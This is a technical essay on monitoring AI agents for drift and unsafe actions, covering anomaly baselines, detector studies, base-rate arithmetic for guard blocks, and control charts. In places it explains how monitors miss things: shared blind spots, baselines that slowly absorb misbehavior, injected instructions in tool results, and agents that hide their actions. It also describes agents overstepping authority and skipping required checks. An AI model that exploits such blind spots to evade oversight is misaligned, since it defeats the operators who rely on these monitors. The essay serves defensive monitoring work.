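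Suppose the shop has given the agent access to a courier service that the agent has never used. A customer wants to return a sofa, and the agent books a collection, as the shop intended.

| Run | Probabilities | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Look up customer, open order, issue refund | 0.6, 0.7, 0.5 | 0.52 |
| Look up customer, open order, export customer list | 0.6, 0.7, 0.001 | 2.59 |
| Look up customer, open order, book courier | 0.6, 0.7, 0.001 | 2.59 |

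The data theft and the sofa collection get the same score because neither appears in the baseline, so no threshold can separate them. The operator needs other information, such as what the customer asked for.

A common way to set the threshold is to take a high percentile of the scores in the reference period. At the 99th percentile, about 1% of ordinary runs will exceed the threshold, so an agent with 1,000 runs a day will produce about ten alerts a day even if nothing is wrong.

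Averaging also hides a single bad call in a long run. If the export is one of 50 calls and the rest are as ordinary as those in the refund, the score is only about 0.65. Recording the highest surprisal in each run avoids this, as long as the operator compares runs of similar length.

Looking back only one call can lose little information. *Taxi* (2026) examined how agents move between 29 kinds of behavior while judging whether flagged code is vulnerable. Knowing the current behavior reduced uncertainty about the next from about 4.2 to 3.3 bits, and knowing the previous one as well reduced it by at most another 0.02. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) uses similar models to generate tool sequences, on the grounds that the appropriate next tool often depends on the last few.

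Ignoring the arguments hurts detection more. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) trained classifiers to recognize sessions in which an attacker had altered the inputs or outputs of tools. He measured them by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random bad case above a random good one, where 0.5 is guessing. A classifier given tool names and a few simple measurements reached 0.64. The best classifier given the text of the arguments and responses reached 0.975, caught 93% of attacks and flagged 7% of harmless sessions. Another classifier that used the text caught only 37% of the attacks that altered just an input. An agent that deletes the wrong person's job makes a similarly small change, so a baseline would probably miss many such oversteps too.

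### Other ways to score a run

Clustering groups similar normal runs and scores a new run by its distance from the nearest group. It can be combined with a graph method, which represents a run as a network of steps and records which steps used the output of others. *Skynet* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) combines the two. It trains a model on normal runs and on copies altered to break one regularity, for example by adding a loop of retries. The model turns each run into a list of numbers, and the software sorts the normal runs into 150 groups.

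An autoencoder trained only on normal runs learns to compress and reconstruct them. It should reconstruct unusual runs badly, so the size of the error serves as an anomaly score. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) combines this score with a measure of how well the run fits the task. Simpler detectors that averaged all the steps of a run did badly, partly because averaging diluted the effect of unusual steps. An isolation forest and a one-class SVM, two standard detectors of this kind, had precisions of 0.43 and 0.45 on a test in which 46% of runs were anomalous, so they did no better than flagging runs at random.

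A language model can also read a run and judge whether it is anomalous. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a set of 63,484 trajectories, half with synthetic anomalies. They fine-tuned a small model on about 90% of the set to make this judgment and find the step where the run went wrong, and kept the rest for testing. Their anomalies are mistakes, needless steps and failures to stop, so a flagged run may only be inefficient.

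### Results on agent trajectories

Three of these systems have results for both detection and false alarms. The figures for Liu, Ruan and colleagues' system are for the version that used DeepSeek-V3. The false positive rates for their system and Advani's are approximate and were calculated from the published precision.

| Study | Anomalous runs in the test | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
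| Liu and colleagues, clinic agent | 300, constructed | 96% | 3% |
| Liu and colleagues, purchasing agent | 300, constructed | 93% | 7% |
| Advani | 836, written by GPT-5 | 91% | 5% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 808, from three public benchmarks | 89% | 0.9% |

The clinic and purchasing results support using a baseline, because DeepSeek-V3 alone caught only 78% and 76% of the same anomalies. Liu, Ruan and colleagues also tried their system on a production agent at a technology company, where it caught 132 of the 140 disruptions that testers planted in the agent's usual sequence of steps. In one, hidden instructions in a configuration file made the agent write its report before checking its findings. Like the earlier anomalies, these were created for the test, and the paper gives no false positive rate for the trial.

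Advani's synthetic anomalies are often odd but not dangerous. In one, an agent handling a phone contract also checks for scheduled maintenance on the phone masts. Advani's system also flagged 86% of 3,802 runs from a security benchmark and 92% of 184 logs of real failures. Those sets contained no normal runs, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

Zhang and colleagues report a low false positive rate, but their normal and anomalous runs came from different datasets, so the detector may have learned partly to recognize where a run came from. The normal runs were household, science and shopping tasks in simulated environments. The result on ATBench, the hardest of the three benchmarks, is probably the most informative. Recall there was 83%, and the misses were concentrated among hidden instructions in tool results and failures the agent caused itself, which looked most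 like normal runs. Failures of the second kind matter most to an operator tracking drift.

How researchers split their data can also inflate results. When the same tasks appeared in both training and testing, the AUROC of Zavrak's classifier without the arguments rose from 0.64 to 0.90, because it could recognize tasks instead of attacks. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, trained five detectors on synthetic runs and tested them on recorded runs from another benchmark. All five scored between 0.47 and 0.52, about the same as chance. A language model that had not been trained on either benchmark scored 0.93 by judging whether each action served the user's request. Comparing an action with the request seems to carry over to new settings much better than comparing it with patterns learned from another dataset.

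### Deviation in the user's prompts

*Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) describes a detector that looks for "persona drift" in coding agents without using their tool calls. The detector compares each user prompt with short descriptions of good habits, such as testing a deployment by opening the live page, and bad ones, such as putting a password in the code. The score is the prompt's average similarity to the three closest good descriptions minus its average similarity to the three closest bad ones. If the score falls low enough, the software warns the agent.

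The detector first reached an AUROC of 0.84 on 100 prompts that Wang had written. Wang then reworded ten of the prompts it had misjudged, added them to the bad descriptions, and tested the detector on the same 100 prompts again, where it reached 0.92. The abstract also gives 0.83 for prompts from real sessions, labeled by a language model, but Wang writes later in the paper that the results of this test are still to come.

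Wang acknowledges that the main test set is synthetic, that no long-term study of real use exists, and that the users so far are Wang and a small private group. The warnings barely changed what agents did. Across 120 paired comparisons on six models, the average safety score rose by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The only clear improvement was in agents' resistance to inventing past agreements, which rose by 0.07.

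The score also depends on what users write, which is a more basic problem for measuring behavioral drift. The detector could help an operator notice that the work has changed, but it can't show whether the agent exceeds its authority more often.

### Rare acts and bad habits

The sofa collection is a typical false alarm, and real logs contain more mundane ones. Many of the rare transitions in *IDE-Bench* came from seldom-used tools or from failures that produced malformed log entries. In Abbasi and colleagues' tests, one detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless runs and 39% of harmless runs meant to be hard to tell from attacks, so most of its alerts would be false when real attacks are rare.

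A detector that flags surprising actions can also miss misbehavior that is common. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026) analyzed 347 runs of one agent and found that after executing a step, it executed another 68% of the time and verified its work only 2.1% of the time. Against that baseline, executing another step has a surprisal of 0.39 nats and verifying has a surprisal of 3.9, so the detector would score the good habit as ten times as surprising as the bad one.

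An operator can correct for this by scoring how dangerous a state is instead of how unusual a tool is. *SafetyDrift* (2026) fits the same kind of transition model to 285 labeled runs, using five risk levels from safe to violated. An agent at the "mild" level had a 13% chance of moving to a violation on its next step. Unlike counting tool names, this method requires someone to label the runs against a fixed standard of authorization. For routine use, it may be enough to write a rule for every required check and use the baseline to find unexpected behavior.

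### After a new release

A new model can make the whole baseline obsolete. In *Taxi*, Claude and DeepSeek models tended to consult a tool that lists known vulnerability patterns just before reaching a conclusion, but the Gemini models rarely did. An operator who switched from Gemini to Claude would see a burst of anomalous transitions, even if the new model was more careful.

New tools have a similar effect. Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of tools from their detectors to make familiar tools look new. One detector's false positive rate rose from 4.5% with no names hidden to 74% with all of them hidden. Hiding some names at random during training kept the rate between 5% and 7%, but the detector still became worse at ranking attacks above harmless runs as more names were hidden.

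Resetting the threshold brings the number of alerts back down, but it can leave most attacks undetected. In a related test, where all the tools came from an unfamiliar field, Abbasi and colleagues reset thresholds using 200 unlabeled runs. At an attack rate of 2%, one detector then caught only 12% to 27% of attacks, compared with 68% on familiar tools, even though the alert count would have looked normal.

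It is safer to run the old and new versions on the same tasks before the switch, then build a separate baseline for the new version. This takes computing time, and the tasks may not represent real use. Reviewers also need to check a sample of the new runs for unauthorized acts, or the new version's bad habits will become part of its baseline.

### Baselines that absorb drift

Many operators will want a baseline that updates automatically so that new but legitimate work stops setting off alerts, but such a baseline can also absorb gradual misbehavior. Suppose an agent skips a required check in 1% of deployments, and this rate grows by a quarter every month, reaching about 15% after a year. If the baseline is rebuilt each month from the previous month's runs, each comparison shows only a 25% increase, while a comparison with the first month shows an almost fifteenfold one by the end of the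 year.

The alerts can be misleading. If the operator flags calls with a surprisal above 3 (a probability below about 5%), alerts about the skipped check rise for eight months and stop in the ninth, even though the agent is by then skipping the check more often than ever.

New data can't correct errors in a baseline that only grows. In Liu, Ruan and colleagues' system, for example, new data can add relationships between tools but never remove old ones. If one bad sequence gets into the normal runs, the software will keep treating that order of calls as normal.

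The main remedy is to freeze a reference period and compare every later month with it. Someone should first review a sample of runs from that period, because the frozen baseline will treat any misbehavior in it as normal. A frozen baseline also goes out of date. The shop's would flag every courier booking until someone approved the new tool, and each approval takes time and could add misbehavior to the baseline. An operator can run an updating baseline alongside the frozen one to catch sudden changes, and use the frozen one to measure drift.

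When a detector has to be updated, a fixed test can limit the damage. Wang's software adjusts its descriptions when users label alerts as right or wrong, but it accepts the new descriptions automatically only if they raise AUROC on a fixed set of prompts by more than 0.005. This check protects against the detector getting worse at what the test covers, but someone has to keep the test relevant without tuning the detector to it.

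Separate baselines for each type of task make unusual behavior easier to see, since a database export may be routine in a monthly report but alarming in a refund. When Zhang and colleagues replaced their 150 groups of normal runs with a single group, recall fell by about a third and false alarms changed little.

However, each separate baseline has less data. If the shop splits its records into ten equal parts, each part contains only 98 cases of the agent opening an order. A call that has never followed that step then gets a probability of 1/118 instead of 1/1,000, and its surprisal falls from 6.9 to 4.8, so a strange call stands out less. The shop also needs a reliable way to assign each run to a task type, preferably from the user's request. If it used the agent's calls instead, a refund run that exported the customer list might be filed as a monthly report and look normal.

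## Base rates and false alarms

In tests, Zhang and colleagues' anomaly detector caught 89% of anomalous runs and flagged 0.9% of normal ones. Suppose it performs equally well on an operator's 10,000 runs, 10 of which are unsafe. It would flag about 9 of the unsafe runs and about 90 of the 9,990 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 11 would be correct. Most flags would be false alarms despite the low error rate, because harmless runs far outnumber unsafe ones.

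### How to calculate precision

The share of flagged cases that are truly unsafe is the monitor's precision. To calculate it, let $p$ be the base rate, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false positive rate. Unsafe cases make up a share $p$ of the total and the monitor flags a fraction $r$ of them, which gives $pr$. Harmless cases make up the other $1-p$ and the monitor flags a fraction $f$ of them, which gives $(1-p)f$. Therefore

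$$\text{precision} = \frac{pr}{pr + (1-p)f}.$$

The same relationship is simpler in odds:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{r}{f}.$$

A flag multiplies the odds that a case is unsafe by $r/f$. For the anomaly detector, $r/f$ is about 99, so a flag raises odds of 1 to 999 to only about 1 to 10.

Judging a flag by the detector's accuracy while ignoring $p$ is the base-rate fallacy. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) shows how much the base rate matters for language models used as monitors. In the benchmark, a model sees the harmless-looking first steps of a trajectory and predicts whether the rest will turn unethical. No model met both of the benchmark's targets, which were to miss at most 25% of the bad trajectories and to have a precision of at least 70% at a base rate of 8%.

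The 8% rate of bad trajectories is generous. The researchers had no figure for agents, so they used the rough share of malicious requests among users' queries. At that rate, Gemma3-27B missed 14% of bad trajectories and 35% of its flags were correct, which implies a false positive rate of about 14%. With the same error rates, if only one trajectory in 10,000 were bad, about one in 1,600 of its flags would be correct.

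### Axelsson's argument

Computer security researchers had the same problem with software that searches logs for break-ins. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that false alarms limit such software more than missed attacks do.

Axelsson imagined a small office network with a few dozen users, one security officer and a million log records a day. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. A detector that catches both intrusions still needs a false positive rate as low as 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Lowering recall to 70% at that rate reduces precision only to 58%. But if the false positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000, the detector raises about 100 false alarms a day, and precision falls to about 2% even with perfect recall.

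Axelsson then compared this requirement with published tests. The anomaly detectors had false positive rates at least ten times too high. Some detectors that looked for known attack patterns came close to the requirement, though mostly on simulated traffic or a narrow selection of programs. Axelsson concluded that detection was harder than people had thought, but not that it was impossible.

Axelsson acknowledged that his argument depends on a guessed base rate and a somewhat arbitrary choice to treat ten records as one event. Agent operators have to make similar assumptions.

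### What a count of blocked calls contains

Anthropic has published error rates for auto mode, so the same calculation can be done for a real guard. The guard caught 83% of real oversteps and had a false positive rate of 0.4%. The base rate is unpublished, so the table shows results for three assumed values, for an operator whose agents send the guard 100,000 calls a day.

| Assumed base rate | Unsafe calls | Correct blocks | Mistaken blocks | Precision | Rise in total blocks if unsafe calls double |
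|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 83 | 400 | 17% | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 8 | 400 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 0.8 | 400 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

In the middle row, about 8 of 408 blocks are correct. If the agent starts overstepping twice as often, which would be a serious deterioration, the total rises to about 416. The last two columns match because only the correct blocks double, so the total grows by roughly the share that was correct originally.

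If the false positive rate rose from 0.400% to 0.408%, the guard would also make about eight more blocks a day. A slightly different mix of work could easily cause that rise. The raw count of blocked calls is therefore close to useless for detecting drift at this base rate, even before accounting for random daily variation.

Auto mode can still be a good safeguard despite these false alarms. A mistaken block usually makes the agent retry once, while a correct one may save a database, so blocking 50 calls to stop one harmful call can be worthwhile. It is much less worthwhile if a person has to read all 50.

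Precision alone is also a poor way to choose between monitors. In *An Information-Theoretic Measure of Intrusion Detection Capability*, Gu, Fogla and colleagues compare two hypothetical detectors at a base rate of 1 in 100,000. One misses 1% of intrusions and has a false positive rate of 0.2%. The other misses 30% but has a false positive rate of 0.1%. The second has higher precision (0.7% versus 0.5%), even though it misses 30 times as many intrusions.

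Gu and colleagues propose measuring how much of the uncertainty about whether an event is an intrusion the detector's verdict removes. By this measure the first detector is better, scoring 0.49 against 0.34. An operator who knows the costs of a missed attack and a false alarm can compare expected costs instead, but they point out that such costs are usually subjective.

### How far to trust the inputs

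The 83% recall comes from 52 real oversteps, of which auto mode missed about nine. With $\hat m = 9/52$, $n = 52$ and $z = 1.96$, the Wilson formula for a 95% confidence interval gives

$$\frac{\hat m + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat m(1-\hat m)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}} \approx 0.09 \text{ to } 0.30.$$

Recall could therefore be anywhere from 70% to 91%, even before allowing for how selectively Anthropic collected the cases. The figure of nine is also approximate, because the 6.6% miss rate for the guard's first stage doesn't correspond to a whole number out of 52. Anthropic may have averaged several runs.

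Recall has little effect on precision. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, raising recall from 70% to 91% raises precision from 1.7% to 2.2%. The false positive rate matters a little more. Forty blocks in 10,000 calls gives an interval of 0.29% to 0.54%, over which precision falls from 2.8% to 1.5%. The base rate matters far more than either, since precision varies by a factor of about 80 across the table's three values.

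The 0.4% false positive rate also depends on the 10,000 sampled calls being harmless. Anthropic describes them as real calls by employees but doesn't explain how it ruled out unsafe ones. If one call in 1,000 was unsafe, the sample contained ten unsafe calls and the guard probably blocked about eight of them. Then only 32 of the 40 blocks would be mistakes, the false positive rate would be 0.32%, and precision in the table's first row would rise from 17% to 21%. All 40 blocks could even have been correct if about one call in 200 was unsafe. That seems unlikely, but reading the 40 blocked calls would show how many were mistakes.

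### Calls or runs

One objection to Axelsson's argument is that the base rate depends on what one counts. Some network detectors judge single packets of data, while others judge a whole connection, and the share of bad cases differs between the two. Strasburg, Basu and Wong (2016) call this the unit of analysis problem in *A Cross-Domain Comparable Measurement Framework to Quantify Intrusion Detection Effectiveness*. They propose measuring detectors by "signals", the observable signs of an event, so that detectors working on different units can be compared.

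For agents, the obvious larger unit is the run. Suppose the 100,000 daily calls come from 2,000 runs of 50 calls each, and the ten unsafe calls fall in ten different runs. The base rate per run is then 1 in 200, which is 50 times the base rate per call. But a harmless run has 50 chances to trigger a mistaken block, and about 18% of harmless runs will contain at least one. Of the roughly 370 runs with a block, only about nine contain an unsafe call, so precision is still just over 2%.

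The larger unit helps only if the monitor uses it to make better decisions. Suppose a transcript monitor reads each whole run and gives one verdict, with the same recall of 83% and a false positive rate of 1% per run. It would flag about 28 runs a day, eight of them unsafe, for a precision of 29%. A real monitor may not perform this well, but the false positive rate it needs is much less demanding than a guard's.

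Another way to handle false alarms is to wait for more evidence before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyzes waiting-time policies, which avoid both acting on every signal and ignoring them all. Waiting could suit an agent that reads more files than it should, but not one that is about to delete a production database.

### What a second review gains and loses

A further check can raise precision, as auto mode's second stage does. With the first stage alone, 100,000 calls at a base rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce about 9 correct blocks and 8,500 mistaken ones, a precision of 0.1%. The second stage keeps about 89% of the correct blocks but only 5% of the mistaken ones, raising precision to 2%.

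The first stage multiplies the odds by 11 and the second by 19, for a combined factor of about 208. Multiplying the two is valid because the second stage's rates come from cases the first stage had already flagged. It would not be valid to multiply the rates of two monitors that researchers tested separately.

Human reviewers could then check the 408 blocks. Suppose they recognize 95% of the real oversteps and wrongly confirm 1% of the false alarms. They would confirm about eight real oversteps and four false ones, for a precision of 66%. If unsafe calls doubled, the confirmed count would rise from about 12 to 20. The number of confirmed cases is a far better measure of drift than the number of blocks, but it requires people to review 408 cases a day.

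Reviewing the blocks cannot recover the calls the guard let through. Each stage also discards some real cases, so overall recall in this example falls from 83% to 79%. To estimate the true number of unsafe calls, the operator has to divide the confirmed cases by recall. Eight confirmed cases would mean about ten unsafe calls at 83% recall, but about 27 at the 30% recall implied by Ji and colleagues' test on ambiguous maintenance requests. If recall stays the same, the trend in unsafe calls is more reliable than the estimated number.

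Some monitors would be unusable without a second stage. According to *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026), formal monitors, which check recorded runs against precise rules, catch most attacks but flag 29.3% of harmless runs. At that rate, an agent with 10,000 harmless runs a day would trigger over 2,900 false alarms daily.

Software can do part of the second review. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) takes verified safe runs that the monitor accepted and uses them to find safe runs among the alarms. But false alarms are safe runs with features that triggered the monitor, so they differ from the ones it accepted. A program trained only on the accepted runs may reproduce the monitor's mistakes instead of correcting them.

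### Two monitors with the same blind spots

Combining monitors is the other common reply to Axelsson. If two monitors each have a false positive rate of 0.4% and their errors are independent, both will flag only 0.0016% of harmless calls. An operator who acts only when both flag a call would get about seven correct flags and fewer than two false ones from 100,000 calls, for a precision of 81%.

The two monitors' errors are unlikely to be independent, because a harmless command that resembles a dangerous one will often trigger both. If the second monitor also flags half of the first's false alarms, about 200 false alarms remain and precision is only about 3%.

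Misses have the same problem. Suppose the operator instead acts when either monitor flags a call, and each misses 17% of unsafe calls. If their errors were independent, both would miss only 2.9%. But suppose 15% of unsafe calls are hard to recognize, perhaps because the danger depends on who owns a job, which neither monitor can determine. If each monitor misses 90% of the hard calls and about 4% of the rest, each still misses 17% overall, but both miss about 12%, roughly four times the figure for independent errors.

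Auto mode's two stages probably share blind spots, because the same model judges the same input in both. A second monitor that uses a different model or sees different information is more likely to catch what the first misses. The operator can check this by running both monitors on the same labeled cases and counting the unsafe ones that both miss.

In *Principled Reasoning and Practical Applications of Alert Fusion in Intrusion Detection Systems*, Gu, Cárdenas and Lee (2008) estimate how much more often each combination of alarms occurs during attacks than during harmless traffic, and rank the combinations by this ratio. This is a better method than requiring detectors to agree, which adds misses, or acting on any single alarm, which adds false alarms.

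They tried this with three detectors on half an hour of a university's web traffic, into which they had inserted attacks. An alarm from one detector alone deserved priority over a joint alarm from the other two, so a majority vote would have ranked them in the wrong order. The simplest version of the method multiplies the detectors' separate rates, which again assumes independence. Estimating the rates for each combination of alarms directly avoids that assumption, but it requires enough labeled attacks for each combination, which few operators of agents will have.

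### When the count is zero

Operators often find no events of the most severe kind. Suppose an operator has monitored 10 million runs and found none. The true rate may still be above zero, and a simple calculation shows how high it could plausibly be.

Let $q$ be the probability of such an event in each run. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing none in $N$ runs is $(1-q)^N$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $q$ gives

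$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who were reporting operations without a single death or complication, and advised using it for more than 30 patients.

If an operator records no sentinel events in 10 million runs, the upper 95% confidence bound on the event rate is about 3 in 10 million. With 100 million runs planned for next year, the operator could still expect up to about 30 events at rates within that bound.

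This assumes that the monitor would have caught every event. If its recall is $r$, the operator observes events at a rate of only $rq$, so the bound becomes

$$q \approx \frac{3}{rN}.$$

The bound is 3.6 in 10 million at 83% recall and 30 in 10 million at 10% recall. $N$ should count only the runs that the monitor read, so an operator who samples a quarter of the runs has to multiply the bound by four.

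The rule also applies to other claims of zero. A reviewer who reads 3,000 random tool calls and finds none unsafe can conclude only that the base rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, which doesn't exclude the first row of the table for auto mode. In *PreAct-Bench*, GPT-5.4 had 100% precision, meaning it raised no false alarms, but the benchmark contains only 1,000 trajectories. Even if all of them had been harmless, the false positive rate could have been 0.3%, and at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, precision could be as low as 2%.

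O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook, states that the rule requires events to be independent and have a constant probability. An agent's runs often violate both conditions. Suppose the 10 million runs come from 10,000 scheduled jobs that each ran 1,000 times. If every run of a job behaves identically, the record contains only 10,000 independent observations, and the bound rises from 3 in 10 million to 3 in 10,000.

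The truth will usually be somewhere in between. A standard approximation for the effective number of runs is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho},$$

where $m$ is the number of runs per job and $\rho$ is the correlation between runs of the same job. Even a correlation of 0.01 reduces the 10 million runs to about 900,000 and makes the bound 11 times weaker.

A constant probability is just as doubtful, since models, prompts and tools change. If the operator updated the agent last week and has monitored 200,000 runs since, a bound based on those runs alone is 15 in a million. Using the whole record assumes that the update didn't change the probability, which is what drift monitoring is meant to test.

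Recall is the hardest part to estimate, because an operator who has never seen a top-severity event has no real ones to test the monitor on. Operators usually test it on planted cases instead. If it catches 60 out of 60, its miss rate on cases of that kind could still be as high as 5%, by the rule of three. An agent that was deliberately hiding its actions might be much harder to catch. If the monitor can't recognize some type of event at all, a count of zero for that type is no evidence of safety.

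*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining pessimistic estimates compounds the pessimism. If an operator combines the upper bound on the event rate with the lowest plausible recall, the result is more extreme than its 95% label suggests, and can mislead someone choosing between two agents with records of different lengths.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* instead recommends a Bayesian estimate that includes what is already known about similar cases. For example, if a comparable earlier agent had two top-severity events in 5 million runs, the simplest version pools the two agents' records and estimates two events in 15 million runs, or 1.3 in 10 million. That is less than half the rule-of-three bound. It is also a more sensible figure for planning, but only if the earlier agent was comparable and the monitor caught such events equally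 well in both.

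## Telling drift from noise

If reviewers confirm 6 near-misses on Monday and 11 on Tuesday, the agent may have got worse, it may have done more work on Tuesday, or the difference may be due to chance. Dividing each day's count by the amount of work done that day adjusts for workload, and a control chart shows how much variation to expect from chance. Even a real change in the rate can come from something other than the agent.

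### Choosing a denominator

The table describes a made-up agent that oversteps once in every 1,000 state-changing calls in both January and June. By June, users are giving it longer and harder jobs, and they sometimes have to restart one.

| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Runs | 1,000 | 1,250 |
| Hours of agent time | 500 | 1,500 |
| Calls | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| State-changing calls | 4,000 | 30,000 |
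| Unauthorized acts | 4 | 30 |
| Acts per 1,000 tasks | 4 | 30 |
| Acts per 1,000 runs | 4 | 24 |
| Acts per 1,000 hours | 8 | 20 |
| Acts per 1,000 calls | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Acts per 1,000 state-changing calls | 1 | 1 |

Four of the five rates rise even though the agent hasn't changed. The rate per task rises most, because each task now involves over seven times as many chances to overstep. The rate per hour also depends on speed, since a faster model makes more calls in an hour and an agent waiting for a slow test suite makes fewer. The rate per call rises because a larger share of the calls now change something.

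Even the rate per state-changing call can rise without drift, because harder tasks present more obstacles and longer runs go through more compactions. The operator should therefore check whether the rate also rose among runs of the same length and type.

### How long a doubling takes to show

In the earlier example, the guard blocks 408 calls a day, an average of 8.3 of them correctly. If the agents start overstepping twice as often, the guard correctly blocks 8.3 more, and the total rises to about 416.

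If events occur independently and at a constant rate, their daily number follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. For 408 blocks that is about 20 a day, so the extra 8.3 disappear in the ordinary variation. Averaging over $n$ days divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{n}$. The rise reaches three standard deviations, a common threshold, when

$$8.3 = 3\sqrt{\frac{408}{n}}, \qquad n = \frac{9 \times 408}{8.3^2} \approx 53 \text{ days}.$$

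Suppose instead that reviewers read every block and confirm only the 8.3 real near-misses. The same formula gives $9 \times 8.3/8.3^2$, or just over one day, so two full days are enough. Two days are still enough if reviewers make some mistakes, so that the confirmed count rises from 12 to 20.

The estimate of 53 days is optimistic. After 53 days, the average has only about an even chance of having passed the threshold, and reaching an 80% chance takes about 88 days. The estimate also assumes the operator knows the old average exactly. If the operator has to estimate it from a baseline as long as the new period, an even chance requires about 107 days for each period, or about seven months in total. The guard or the work will very probably change in that time as well.

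### The u-chart

A control chart plots a measure over time, with a center line for its usual value and limits that it should seldom cross by chance. Hospitals use such charts for infections, falls and medication errors. For counts of events, Benneyan (2008), in *Design, Use, and Performance of Statistical Control Charts for Clinical Process Improvement*, recommends the u-chart, which plots the number of events per unit of work. Mohammed (2008), in *Plotting basic control charts*, explains step by step how to draw one. Its limits are

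$$\bar u \pm 3\sqrt{\frac{\bar u}{n_t}},$$

where $\bar u$ is the average number of events per unit of work in the baseline and $n_t$ is the amount of work in period $t$.

If the unit is a normal day's work and the baseline is 8.3 confirmed near-misses per unit, the upper limit is 8.3 + 8.6 = 16.9, so 17 near-misses in a normal day trigger an alarm. On a day with half the usual work, $n_t$ is 0.5. The limit rises to 20.5 per full day's work because rates are noisier when there is less work, so 11 near-misses that day trigger an alarm.

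After the rate doubles, each day's count has about a 49% chance of reaching 17, so the chart takes two days on average to raise the alarm. If the rate hasn't changed, the count reaches 17 on about 0.5% of days, or once every 190 days. The usual figure for three-standard-deviation limits is one false alarm every 740 days, but it assumes a bell-shaped distribution. Small counts produce more false alarms because their distribution has a longer upper tail.

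The lower limit is below zero, so a single day's count can never be low enough to signal that the agent has improved. Under Benneyan's formula, the lower limit is above zero only if the expected count is more than 9 per point, which here means plotting two-day totals. Benneyan also recommends an expected count of at least five per point, or three if data are scarce, and collecting 25 to 35 points before concluding that a process is stable. Establishing this baseline takes about a month with daily counts, but six to nine years with the quarterly totals that many companies use in their reports.

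### Gaps between rare events

The u-chart works badly for severe events. Suppose one run in 20,000 contains a severe event and the operator has 2,000 runs a day. A severe event then occurs about every ten days, and each point on the u-chart would have to cover 50 days, or about five events.

Hospitals handle this with the g-chart, which plots the number of cases between one event and the next. *The SQUIRE guidelines for quality improvement reporting* give an example from an intensive care unit that plotted the number of days between bloodstream infections from catheters. The baseline had 39 points from 34 months, or about one infection every 26 days. An operator of agents can plot the number of runs between severe events in the same way.

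If $q$ is the chance of an event in each run, the center line and limits are

$$\frac{1-q}{q} \pm L\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q^2}},$$

where $L$ is the number of standard deviations. For $q = 1/20{,}000$, both the average gap and its standard deviation are about 20,000 runs. Three standard deviations below the average is far below zero. When an agent gets worse, the gaps get shorter, and no gap can be short enough to cross a limit below zero.

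*Comparison of control charts for monitoring clinical performance using binary data* (Neuburger, Walker and colleagues, 2017) found that its g-chart could detect falls in the event rate but not increases. Benneyan maintains that g-charts can detect increases if the limits come from probabilities instead of standard deviations. Both are right, but the result depends heavily on the probability chosen.

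The upper limit of a conventional chart is exceeded by chance 0.135% of the time. Using the same probability for short gaps between events gives a lower limit of 27 runs in this example. If the event rate doubled, it would take about 370 more events, or five years, before two occurred that close together. With a 5% limit, two events within about 1,000 runs (half a day) trigger the alarm. This limit detects a doubling after about 51 days on average and raises a false alarm about every 200 days.

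A single gap between events carries little information, so it is usually better to accumulate evidence from several. *CUSUM Design for Detection of Event-rate Increases for a Poisson Process* (Bourke, 2021) provides tables for doing this.

### The CUSUM

CUSUM is short for cumulative sum. For daily counts, the Poisson version is

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - k), \qquad k = \frac{\lambda_1 - \lambda_0}{\ln(\lambda_1/\lambda_0)},$$

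where $x_t$ is the day's count, $\lambda_0$ is the usual daily average and $\lambda_1$ is the average the operator wants to detect. The alarm goes off when $S_t$ reaches a threshold $h$.

We get $k$ by comparing how probable the day's count is under each average. The logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities is $x_t \ln(\lambda_1/\lambda_0) - (\lambda_1 - \lambda_0)$, and dividing by $\ln(\lambda_1/\lambda_0)$ gives $x_t - k$. The sum therefore measures the accumulated evidence for the higher average. It never falls below zero, so a long quiet period can't offset a later rise.

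For a rise from 8.3 to 16.6 confirmed near-misses a day, $k = 8.3/\ln 2 \approx 12$. In this constructed example, the rate doubles on day 4 and $h$ is 7.

| Day | Near-misses | Change in the sum | $S_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | 14 | +2 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | −5 | 0 |
| 4 | 15 | +3 | 3 |
| 5 | 16 | +4 | 7 (alarm) |

The u-chart would not have raised an alarm, because no day reached 17. With these settings, the CUSUM takes 2.2 days on average to detect a doubling and raises a false alarm about every 550 days. The u-chart takes 2.0 days on average and raises a false alarm about every 190 days. Raising $h$ by one roughly doubles the CUSUM's time between false alarms and delays detection by only about five hours.

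The statistical language R has free functions for these calculations. Knoth's *pois.cusum.arl* calculates the average time to an alarm, and *pois.cusum.crit.L0L1*, described in R Documentation, finds $k$ and $h$ for a desired false alarm rate and detection delay.

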